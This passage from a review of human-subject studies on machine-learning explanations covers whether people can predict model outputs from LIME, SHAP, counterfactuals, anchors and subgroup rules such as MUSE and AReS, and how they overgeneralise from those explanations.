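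Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons. Maps that scored better on a deletion check were not more useful, and if anything were less so. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity did not explain the failure on foxes. The best predictor of usefulness was how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. Highlighting snow or grass is enough to show what the model relies on, but highlighting a fox's ears does not show whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour.

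This account is plausible, but it rests on correlations across only three image tasks. The husky task was also unusually easy to generalise from, because one easily recognised rule covered much of the model's behaviour. People could learn it from a few images and apply it to the rest. Reasons that vary between subgroups, as in the loan model, would be harder to learn this way.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty under more controlled conditions. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI classified by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch but not which of the two it contained, so it could stay visible during the test without giving away the answer. Even with perfectly accurate heatmaps, participants averaged 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When only 70% of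 the highlighted area was correct, accuracy fell to 54%.

Few participants scored close to the 69% average. Of the 51 people with accurate heatmaps, 23 scored at least 80%, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The experiment had no condition without heatmaps, so it measures how much inaccurate explanations worsen people's predictions, but not whether having an explanation is better than having none.

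### LIME and SHAP compared

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME and SHAP, two explanation tools that developers often use. The study tested 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, using a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes; 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. Participants studied one explained prediction from each class and then predicted the model's output for two other homes, both of which the model had misclassified.

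LIME users gave the right answer 20 times out of 48 (42%) and SHAP users 15 times out of 44 (34%), a difference that was not significant. Guessing among three classes would give 33%. Participants then saw explanations of misclassified homes and counterfactual examples, and answered the same questions again. Accuracy rose to 65% for LIME and 52% for SHAP.

Jalali and colleagues conclude that such examples help people understand a model, especially examples near its decision boundary. That may be right, but the test used the same two homes both times, and no group repeated it without the extra explanations, so some of the improvement could come from people having already thought about these homes. The comparison also doesn't show whether LIME or SHAP is better than no explanation.

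The interviews are more informative about why people struggled to generalise. About three quarters of participants said the first set of explanations did not contain enough information to apply to a new home. LIME users were confused when the explanation of one low-priced home referred to values of a feature between 0.26 and 0.36, and another to values below 0.26. SHAP users were misled because the charts had different scales, so a long bar could represent a small contribution. Both problems arise only when someone compares explanations, so a researcher who checked each explanation separately could miss these problems.

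### The wider pattern

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations with people. They separated objective understanding, which researchers measure with tasks such as simulation, from subjective understanding, which participants report themselves. Eight papers found that explanations improved objective understanding compared with no explanation, and seven found no gain, a loss or a mixed result. Four papers are in both groups because their results varied with the explanation, data or task. For subjective understanding, eight papers found gains and three did not.

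So people can feel that they understand a model without being able to predict it. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system had reached its prediction. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and 5.3 on tabular data. On tabular data, the combined explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, behind LIME, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Baer and colleagues also found only weak correlations between ratings and accuracy. In the group for which 70% of the highlighted area was correct, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than chance.

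Recent experiments are not much more encouraging. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) divided 236 people into groups that received feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals, counterfactuals that gave ranges of values, or no explanations. Participants first estimated house prices with the AI's prediction in view, then guessed what the AI would predict for other houses, without its help. Counterfactuals with ranges made people's price estimates more accurate in the first task, but no group was significantly better at guessing the AI's predictions in the second. However, the first task gave people little reason to study how the AI worked, since they were trying to estimate the true price.

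None of these experiments repeats Hase and Bansal's design exactly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adapts their before-and-after comparison to language models that explain their own answers. Other researchers replace the human participants with language models to save money, but Poché and colleagues warn that these models can bypass the explanations.

### What an average gain can hide

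The main results of these experiments are averages over the test cases. Like a rule's precision, an average gain weights each subgroup g by its share s of the cases:

average gain = Σ over g of s(g) × gain(g)

Suppose researchers ask people to predict a model's decisions on loan applicants with an income of at least 40, 80% of whom are employees and the rest self-employed. People who have seen only examples predict correctly for 80% of the employees and 60% of the self-employed, because they have noticed that the model rejects some self-employed applicants. People who have also seen explanations conclude that the model always approves applicants with an income of at least 40.

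| Test cases | Share | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 80% | 80% | 100% | +20 |
| Self-employed | 20% | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| All | 100% | 76% | 90% | +14 |

The explanations have raised people's average accuracy but made them worse at predicting decisions about the self-employed. If the self-employed made up 5% of the cases and accuracy on them fell from 100% to zero, a gain of 20 points on everyone else would still raise average accuracy by 14 points.

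These figures are hypothetical, but the published averages do not rule out the same pattern. LIME's gain of 11.3 points on the Adult data could consist of a gain of 13.6 points on 90% of the cases and a loss of 10 on the rest, or it could be the same for all cases. An average gain of zero does not show that explanations are useless either, since people may have got better at predicting one subgroup and worse at predicting another.

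The average also depends on how researchers choose the cases. The Adult model in Hase and Bansal's experiment was right about 83% of the time, but half of the inputs in their forward test were ones it got wrong. Suppose explanations raised people's accuracy by 15 points on inputs the model got right and lowered it by 5 on inputs it got wrong. The average gain would be 5 points on the balanced test but nearly 12 on a random sample of inputs. Balancing gives more weight to the model's errors, which are a rare but important subgroup, but the loss would be visible only if results for those errors were reported separately.

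### What a report by subgroup would need

Most existing experiments are too small to split into subgroups afterwards. A subgroup making up 10% of the cases would supply about two of the 21 test images each person saw in Colin and colleagues' experiment. In a Hase and Bansal test with 32 items, it would supply about three, answered by about four people in each condition. Researchers who want results for a subgroup therefore have to deliberately include more of its members. If they also want an overall average, they have to weight the results by the subgroups' real shares.

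Baer and colleagues give a useful starting point for choosing the number of participants. They calculated that 50 people per condition, with 20 test cases each, gave them an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 8.6 points between conditions, assuming that people's scores had a standard deviation of 17.3 points.

With fewer cases, each person's score becomes noisier. If m is the number of test cases from the subgroup, p the average accuracy and B the variance in people's underlying ability, then:

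variance of scores = B + p(1 − p)/m

With p = 0.7, Baer and colleagues' assumption implies that B is about 0.019. The rest follows from the formula:

| Test cases from the subgroup per person | Smallest difference that 50 people per condition could detect | People per condition needed to detect 8.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.6 points | 50 |
| 4 | 13.3 points | 120 |
| 1 | 23.8 points | 380 |

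The calculation covers a change in one direction only. To detect either a gain or a loss of 8.6 points, researchers would need about 64 people per condition with 20 cases each. Covering both employees and the self-employed would take 40 test cases per person, 20 for each group, and about 130 people across two conditions. This seems feasible, since Baer and colleagues' participants completed 40 cases, including training, in a median of about 12 minutes.

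Showing that the gain itself differs between the two subgroups takes more people. The number doubles to about 255 if people's scores on one subgroup are unrelated to their scores on the other, but fewer are needed if people who do well on one also tend to do well on the other. Different participants should also see different members of each subgroup, because otherwise the result may be specific to the 20 applicants shown.

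Researchers would also have to report which explanations people saw while learning. A random set of 16 examples has a 44% chance of containing nobody from a subgroup that makes up 5% of the cases. Poor accuracy on that subgroup could mean that people had misunderstood its explanations or that they had never seen one. Researchers could distinguish the two by reporting results separately for participants who had and had not seen a member of the subgroup. They could also ask about the subgroup directly, for example by asking how many of 20 self-employed applicants with an income of at least 40 the model would approve.

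## What do people wrongly infer from an explanation?

Someone can wrongly predict a model's output because they misread an explanation, or because they understood it but applied it to cases it doesn't cover. In the loan example, the employee's explanation is "approved because your income is at least 40". A reader who thinks the model approves incomes of at most 40 has misread it, while one who thinks the model approves everyone with an income of at least 40 has overgeneralised. Clearer wording might prevent misreading, but people can overgeneralise even from an explanation as clear as this one. Simulation experiments usually count both errors as the same wrong answer, so telling them apart requires other kinds of test.

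### The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question about the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with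 607 people in total.

Rozenblit and Keil proposed several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand a system, and *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) argues that two of them apply to explanations of models. First, people who can name a system's parts tend to think they know how the parts interact. A feature attribution names the features but hides most of their interactions. Second, people overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. After reading several explanations, they may remember only a rough summary and not notice that it contradicts some of the cases.

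*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also make wrong inferences because they confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. An employee who has learned that an income of 40 is enough knows how to get a loan, but could easily mistake this for knowing how the model decides.

### Explaining and exceptions

The illusion concerns how much people think they know. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) instead tested what people learn, and found that explaining things can make them worse at learning exceptions.

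In their first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had a unique colour, a feature that suited it to a hot or cold climate, and three irrelevant features. Participants could either memorise which colour belonged to which category or notice that one category was for cold climates. For half of the participants, the climate pattern always held. For the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke it. After each answer, participants were told the right category and then either explained aloud why the vehicle might belong there or said whatever they were thinking. They went through the ten vehicles until they got all of them right, up to 15 rounds.

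When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, explaining did no harm and may have helped slightly. In both cases, people who explained learned more about the climate features and less about the colours.

The second experiment asked 164 people to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer, again with or without exceptions. One group explained each person's behaviour while studying, and the other expected to explain it later. When there were exceptions, the group that explained while studying made more errors, especially on the exceptions. The difference remained in the fifth and last round, when participants had already seen the right answer for each exception several times.

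Williams and colleagues conclude that asking "why?" sends people looking for a broad pattern, because a good explanation usually presents a case as an instance of one. This would explain why the reader in the loan example turned a reason for one approval into a rule about everyone. However, participants in these experiments produced their own explanations, whereas someone who receives a SHAP chart may think much less. The exceptions in the experiments also had nothing in common, so people could only memorise them. The loan model's exceptions are all self-employed, and a person who tried to explain one of them might discover that.

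### Beliefs about a whole model

Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion with machine learning explanations. They supervised 40 participants, mostly students, over video calls and recruited another 107 people online. Few in either group had practical knowledge of AI. Participants played private lenders who saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. A random forest of 100 decision trees made the predictions from seven features. Red and blue shading showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. Participants could also load 16 more requests, or make up a request and see its prediction.

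Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 after each stage:

| Rating given after | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Studying predictions with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing which predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

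63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online participants lowered their rating between studying the explanations and seeing their results. The test had eight questions about single loan requests, not a subgroup. Supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing, so they had learned a little about the model.

The supervised group lowered their ratings after writing, before anyone had given them new information, so their drop is the closest match to the original illusion. Online participants spent less time on the task and hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. The final drop in their ratings is partly a reasonable response to a poor score.

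The explanations may not have caused most of the overconfidence. Online participants already rated themselves at 4.33 before they saw any, and the explanations added only 0.42 points. Their final rating was lower than their first. No participants did the writing and testing without explanations, so the study cannot show whether SHAP made the illusion worse. The ratings were also not very high, since 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features and only 7 included their interactions.

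Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how people arrive at beliefs about subgroups. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which made no sense to them. They had overlooked another feature that also affected those cases. Another believed that credit history affected the predictions independently of everything else, until an outlier contradicted this. Some assumed that a feature always pushed predictions in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when the direction changed. Some said it was hard to know when to generalise from an outlier. Participants also asked for groups of similar cases in which features had consistent effects, which is close to asking for subgroup explanations.

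### Questions with the answer "cannot infer"

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues separated misreading from overinterpretation by asking two questions about each explanation. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease, and both were simple enough to explain exactly, so participants' mistakes could not come from unsound explanations.

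Everyone saw four explanations:

- A decision surface, which maps how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed.
- Feature importance, a chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.
- A counterfactual explanation of one prediction.
- The model's architecture, meaning the tree or the equation itself.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and "cannot infer" was always the right answer for the open statements.

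| Explanation | Right about stated information | Right about unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the 39% for counterfactuals and a regression that Xuan and colleagues report. For example, the odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times (e^0.53) as high for counterfactuals as for model architecture, which gives about 27% for architecture.

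Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. For stated information, people scored higher than this with all four explanations. For unstated information, even the highest score, 39%, is hard to distinguish from guessing, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 46%. The other three scores are below a third, so people were favouring a definite answer rather than simply being confused.

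Participants were also only a little more likely to choose "cannot infer" when it was right than when it was wrong. They chose it an average of 1.875 times in eight questions. Combined with the scores above, this implies that they chose it for roughly 28% of statements where it was right and 19% where it was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to misinterpret. The comparison between decision surfaces and counterfactuals supports this, because for the decision tree both came with the same open statement, that body mass index and glucose were the most influential of the seven features for this person. More people understood the decision surface than the counterfactual, but fewer recognised that it left this statement open. However, there were only four types of explanation, and the other open statements differed, so some may have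 been harder. People's scores on stated information also had no significant relationship with their scores on unstated information, so there was no sign that the individuals who understood more also misinterpreted more.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 72 for stated information and 67 for unstated information, although they were right far less often about unstated information. People who were right about stated information were more confident than those who were wrong, but for unstated information, those who correctly answered "cannot infer" were less confident than those who gave a definite answer. This second difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture, but not for the other two. It could arise partly because people who feel unsure pick "cannot infer", but the least confident quarter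 of participants chose that answer only slightly more often than average (1.95 times).

Most of the open statements were about the case the participant was looking at, and none were about a named subgroup. The study therefore shows that people infer more from an explanation than it supports, but not how far they apply an explanation to other people.

### One applicant's curve, applied to everyone

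*Explanation Navigator* comes closer to that question. For the nine interviews mentioned earlier, Xuan and colleagues chose people without training in machine learning and showed them the three explanations of one applicant's credit score one at a time. They asked which features had mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if it rose, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. The interviewees usually read the explanations correctly when they contained the answer. When they didn't, the interviewees rarely said so, and worked out an answer from their own assumptions:

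| Explanation | Unsupported assumption | Interviewees (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The number shows what would happen if the feature changed | 4 |
| Counterfactual | The features to change were the most important ones | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows how the current value affected the score | 4 |
| ICE curves | The shape or size of a curve shows how important the feature was | 9 |
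| ICE curves | The curve's height at the current value shows what that value contributed | 6 |
| ICE curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 |

One interviewee reasoned that if a feature has a negative number, its value must be low and should go up. This rule fails for a feature such as the share of available credit already used, where a negative number presumably means the value is too high.

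The nine who carried the curves over to other applicants assumed that the model responds to a feature in the same way for everyone. That is true of some models. If a model adds up a separate function gⱼ for each feature j, then changing that feature from a to b changes the output by:

gⱼ(b) − gⱼ(a)

This amount doesn't depend on the other features, so every applicant's curve has the same shape. The credit model was a neural network, which doesn't have to work this way, and the curves didn't show whether it did. In the loan model, the assumption fails for savings.

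In their earlier paper, Xuan and colleagues suggested that showing several explanations together might prevent such errors, since each could fill gaps in the others. They later tried this by putting all three on one dashboard. The interviewees tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the feature attribution seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the method worked. Another found the attribution confusing and ignored it.

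A chatbot that answered questions by producing another suitable explanation did not reliably help either. One interviewee still treated the features in a counterfactual as the important ones after seeing a chart of each feature's actual importance. The nine interviews show how people misinterpret explanations, but they are too few to estimate how often a dashboard would fail.

### Does it help to disclose the limits?

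Xuan and colleagues concluded that people need to learn why their inference doesn't follow, as well as where to find the right answer. They built a chatbot that compares each question with a written description of the current explanation's scope. If the question goes beyond that scope, the chatbot says why the explanation cannot answer it, then presents one that can. For example, it might point out that an ICE curve shows the effect of changing one feature but does not rank features, and then add a feature attribution.

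They tested it online with 316 people. Half saw feature attributions and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group received only the explanations, a second used a version of the chatbot that disclosed limits without offering another explanation, and a third used the full version. Participants practised on two applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it several questions about each. Then, without the chatbot, they answered ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

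| Questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Limits disclosed | Limits disclosed and suitable explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature attribution, in scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature attribution, out of scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, out of scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

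With only a feature attribution, people recognised out-of-scope questions no more often than chance (about 28%). Disclosure alone raised the score by 21 points, and adding a suitable explanation raised it by another 16. For ICE curves, adding the suitable explanation helped more than disclosure did. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing an explanation that does answer the question makes the limits of the original clearer by contrast.

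The totals for feature attributions do not quite match the separate scores for the four in-scope and six out-of-scope questions, which imply totals of 44.3%, 61.5% and 71.6%. The discrepancy hardly changes the size of the improvement.

A more serious worry is that the chatbot may have taught people that "cannot tell" was often the right answer. Someone who gave that answer every time would score 60% overall, better than either group that saw only explanations. The chatbot's instructions also suggested questions very like those in the test, such as whether the explanation holds for other applicants. But people who had only learned to say "cannot tell" would have done worse on the in-scope questions, and accuracy on those rose by about 13 points for both types of explanation with the full chatbot. People must therefore have learned to distinguish at least some of the questions.

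Extra time may explain part of the chatbot groups' gain over explanations alone, since they took about 16 minutes and the others about 10. It can't explain why the full chatbot did better than disclosure alone, because those two groups took almost the same time. No group in the trial received additional explanations without disclosure, so the evidence that this doesn't work still comes from the nine interviews.

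Two of the six out-of-scope questions concerned other applicants. They asked whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants, or whether raising it would increase other applicants' scores. Xuan and colleagues report only a combined score for all six questions. People who saw ICE curves without a chatbot scored 16.4%, so even if all their correct answers were to the two questions about other applicants, they got at most 49% of those right (16.4% × 6/2). At least half of their answers about other applicants were therefore wrong, which fits the interviews. The other groups' combined scores are too high to set a useful limit.

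The chatbot could also calculate feature importance and average predictions for a subgroup, such as applicants with many loans. The trial did not test whether people who asked for these could then predict how the model treats that subgroup.

### Is "cannot tell" too strict?

Both studies by Xuan and colleagues scored an inference as wrong whenever the explanation did not establish it, but did not measure how often such inferences were true of the model. One applicant's ICE curve does not prove that a better payment record would raise other applicants' scores, but in a credit model it probably would for most of them. A person who answers that it would may have misunderstood the explanation's scope, or may have understood it and made a sensible guess.

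Some of the definite answers were poor guesses, however. Xuan and colleagues chose the two features on each decision surface at random from those the model used. The decision tree used three features, so the two shown had a one in three chance of being the most influential for a given person. The logistic regression used seven, so the chance was one in 21. The best guess for a decision surface was therefore "false". For a counterfactual, "true" is easier to defend, because features that appear in the smallest change needed to alter a prediction are more likely to matter. Yet participants were more willing to answer "cannot infer" about counterfactuals than about decision surfaces.

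Asking for probabilities would separate sensible guesses from overconfident ones. A common way to score a probability is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the probability of approval that the person gives, and y is 1 if the model approves the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows this score for the 600 loan applicants with an income of at least 40, with "cannot tell" counted as 50%.

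| Probability of approval given by the reader | Employees (480) | Self-employed (120) | All (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 90% for everyone | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 50% for everyone ("cannot tell") | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% for employees, 50% for the self-employed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Over all 600 applicants, "cannot tell" is the worst answer, and even overgeneralising is much better. For the self-employed, "cannot tell" is as good as any other answer in the table, and overgeneralising is the worst. So whether "cannot tell" is too strict depends on the subgroup in question. Williams and colleagues similarly note that ignoring exceptions can sometimes help learning, for instance when observations are noisy and the exceptions would distract people from a real pattern. However, this does not help the people who are the exceptions.

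The reader also needs a basis for saying 90%. The employee's explanation doesn't provide one, but a rule stated with its precision would. Without such a number, the reader has to guess about other applicants from what they already believe about lenders.

Xuan and colleagues argue that out-of-scope questions should be used alongside tests of whether people can predict a model's outputs, not instead of them. Researchers could first ask whether the explanation is enough to tell how the model treats self-employed applicants, and then ask the earlier question about 20 of them. Someone who understood the employee's explanation would answer "no" to the first question, but could still wrongly guess that the model would approve about 18 of the 20.

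## Do explanations written for whole subgroups work better?

In small studies, people have mostly answered questions about a subgroup correctly when they could see an explanation written for it. In larger studies, where people had to remember explanations or decide what to do about a subgroup's high error rate, subgroup explanations worked only slightly better than simpler alternatives, or no better. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues note in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* that researchers have paid less attention to explanations for groups than to those for single predictions or entire datasets.

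To use a subgroup explanation on a new case, a person has to recognise that the case belongs to the subgroup and then apply the subgroup's rule. Let r be the share of members the person recognises, a their accuracy on those members and b their accuracy on the members they miss. Then:

accuracy on the subgroup = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose someone knows that the loan model requires savings of at least 10 from the self-employed, but the application forms give job titles instead of employment type. They recognise 60% of the self-employed and treat the rest as employees. Among self-employed applicants with an income of at least 40, they will be right about everyone they recognise and about half of the others, so their accuracy is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. Someone who recognises every self-employed applicant but misremembers the savings threshold could get the same score. These two people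 would need different help, so it matters whether a study tests recognising members of the subgroup or remembering its rule.

### Rules that include their conditions

An anchor such as "if the applicant is an employee with an income of at least 40, the model approves" describes the cases it covers. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether this stops people from applying an explanation too widely. In their study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course predicted a model's output for one new case at a time. The students were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

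Two of the tasks used tabular data, one on income (the Adult data) and one on reoffending. In the other two, a model answered questions about a photograph. Participants made predictions before seeing any explanation, after seeing one and, for the tabular data, after seeing a second. Each person used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other.

| Task and number of explanations | Cases answered with LIME | Cases answered with anchors | Answers correct with LIME | Answers correct with anchors |
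|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89% | 43% | 68% | 100% |
| Income, two | 79% | 62% | 90% | 87% |
| Reoffending, one | 55% | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Reoffending, two | 63% | 45% | 73% | 96% |
| First photograph, one | 72% | 32% | 58% | 93% |
| Second photograph, one | 54% | 27% | 76% | 99% |

With anchors, people answered fewer questions but were usually right when they did. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people knew when a rule did not apply. People also answered faster with anchors. On the income data, they took 13 seconds per prediction after seeing one anchor, compared with 29 seconds after one LIME explanation.

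However, people who decline to answer more often can also get fewer cases right. After one explanation on the income data, people with LIME were right on roughly 61% of all cases and wrong on 28%, while those with an anchor were right on 43% and wrong on none. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, anchors score higher in three of the six rows and LIME in the other three. Anchors are clearly better only when avoiding a wrong answer matters more than getting a right one.

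It is also unclear how closely people followed the anchors' conditions, because the results do not distinguish cases that an anchor covered from those it didn't. In a separate simulation on the income data, a single anchor applied to between 8% and 11% of cases on average, yet people who had seen one anchor answered for 43% of cases. Perhaps they saw an unusually broad anchor or also used what they had learned from earlier predictions.

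An anchor's conditions help people recognise the cases it covers, but people learn nothing from it about other cases. A reader with the anchor for employees would rightly decline to predict the decision for a self-employed applicant, which avoids the overgeneralising described earlier. They would still not know that savings matter for self-employed applicants.

### Explanations for subgroups that the user chooses

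*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, a method that lets the user choose which subgroups to compare. MUSE produces rules on two levels, with outer conditions that define subgroups and inner rules that describe the model's decisions within each one. For the loan model, a user could ask to compare employees with the self-employed, and ideally MUSE would give each group its own approval rule.

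MUSE starts from combinations of conditions that occur often in the data. If the user names features of interest, only those can appear in the outer conditions. MUSE then searches for a set of rules that disagrees with the model on few cases, covers many cases, and has few conditions and little overlap. Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules and five subgroups in their experiments.

They tested MUSE on a neural network that predicted depression. They gave 33 people explanations from either MUSE or one of two other rule-based methods, and asked each person five questions. One question was whether a woman aged 65 would certainly count as healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. This is a question about a subgroup, because the answer has to hold for every woman of that age. Another 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE explanations customised to each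 question. For a question about a patient who smokes and doesn't exercise, for example, the outer conditions included smoking and exercise.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE, not customised | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable decision sets (unordered rules) | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision lists (ordered rules) | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

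The differences in accuracy are less impressive than they look. If the 33 people were split evenly, each group answered 55 questions, and the four percentages correspond to about one, three, six and nine mistakes. The time savings are larger and suggest that people find an explanation easier to read when it is organised around the subgroup.

The main limitation is that Lakkaraju and colleagues scored the answers against the explanation, not the neural network's predictions. The explanation was on screen, so the test measured how well people could read it. On the same data, MUSE explanations with an average of ten conditions per rule had a fidelity of about 80%, so even someone who read one perfectly would be wrong about the network's prediction in about one case in five. *How do I fool you?* (2019) adapts MUSE to produce deliberately misleading explanations, which keep a high fidelity while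 leaving out features that the designer wants to hide.

Lakkaraju and colleagues planned to run the same test with LIME, but people in early trials found the questions almost impossible to answer because LIME doesn't show which cases its weights apply to. The team instead asked 12 people which explanation they would rather use for such questions, and all 12 chose MUSE. This preference may not extend to text, where subgroups are harder to describe with simple conditions. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), 20 researchers and postgraduates rated explanations from three methods, including LIME and MUSE, without having to predict anything. They gave MUSE the lowest scores for text.

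### Do some groups have to change more than others?

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, use the same two-level structure for counterfactual explanations. Recourse is a change that would reverse an unfavourable decision. Their method, AReS, summarises the recourse available to each subgroup. For the loan model, a summary could include these rules:

- For employees, if income is below 40, raise it to at least 40.
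- For the self-employed, if income is at least 40 and savings are below 10, raise savings to at least 10.

An auditor who read both rules would notice the extra requirement for the self-employed. To find such rules, AReS looks for easy changes that work for as many rejected people as possible, while keeping the summary short. It uses experts' comparisons of pairs of features to estimate how hard each feature is to change. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju generated these comparisons at random, so the difficulty estimates they report do not reflect what real applicants would find difficult.

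A study with 21 participants tested whether people could spot discrimination by a model that required members of one race to change twice as many features as others to reverse an unfavourable prediction. Some participants saw an AReS summary organised by race, and the rest saw averages of individual recourses produced by a LIME-based method. They then said whether the model was biased against a racial group and, if so, described how. The study therefore tested whether they understood how the model treats whole subgroups, rather than whether they could predict its output for another person.

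Nine of ten people with AReS detected the bias and seven described it correctly. Of the ten who saw averages, two detected it and none described it correctly (Rawal and Lakkaraju left out one response because the evaluators disagreed about it). A difference as large as nine against two would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so it is convincing despite the small sample. In a further test with 36 people, the results depended on the model:

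| Model | Detected bias with AReS | Detected bias with averages | Described bias with AReS | Described bias with averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

These percentages fit groups of nine people, which would mean that eight people in one group and four in the other detected the neural network's bias. That difference could easily be due to chance.

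The set-up of the 21-person test also favoured AReS. Rawal and Lakkaraju built the biased model from the same kind of two-level rules that AReS produces, and they report in the appendix that AReS recovered it exactly while the averaged summaries were incorrect. Because the test compared a correct summary with an incorrect one, it shows that people can read a correct subgroup summary, but not that a summary by subgroup is better than equally accurate information about individuals.

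Every model in these tests was biased, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on detection. This matters because Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that AReS can report biases that do not exist and hide real ones, especially in subgroups with few members. The changes it recommends to applicants can also be wrong. In their test on German credit data with a random forest, these changes reversed the decision for only 40% of rejected applicants. They recommend showing each rule with its own accuracy, which would give an auditor some warning.

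### One counterfactual for several people

All of these methods give the reader a rule with a stated condition. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether people can work out a pattern from explanations of single cases when similar cases get consistent explanations. The idea came from dairy farmers who were trying out a model that predicted udder infections. They often saw predictions for several similar cows at once and thought a shared explanation would make it easier to spot a pattern of illness in the herd.

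Suppose the loan model rejects three self-employed people who have enough income but savings of 2, 5 and 8. From separate counterfactuals, they might learn that savings of 15, 11 and 20, respectively, would have led to approval. All three counterfactuals are true, but they obscure the threshold. A group counterfactual gives everyone the same target, such as savings of 11.

The algorithm finds a shared target in five steps:

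1. Take one case and its nearest neighbours with the same prediction, for a group of five.
2. Generate an ordinary counterfactual for each member and note which features change most often.
3. Sample values of those features from real cases with the opposite prediction.
4. Substitute each sampled set of values into all five cases and run the model on the results.
5. Keep the values that change the prediction for the most members.

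The sampled values come from real cases, so they are possible for someone, but they may not be realistic for these five people. Each group consists of cases that are similar overall but do not necessarily share a property that anyone could name. For example, a group of neighbours in the loan data could include both employees and self-employed people.

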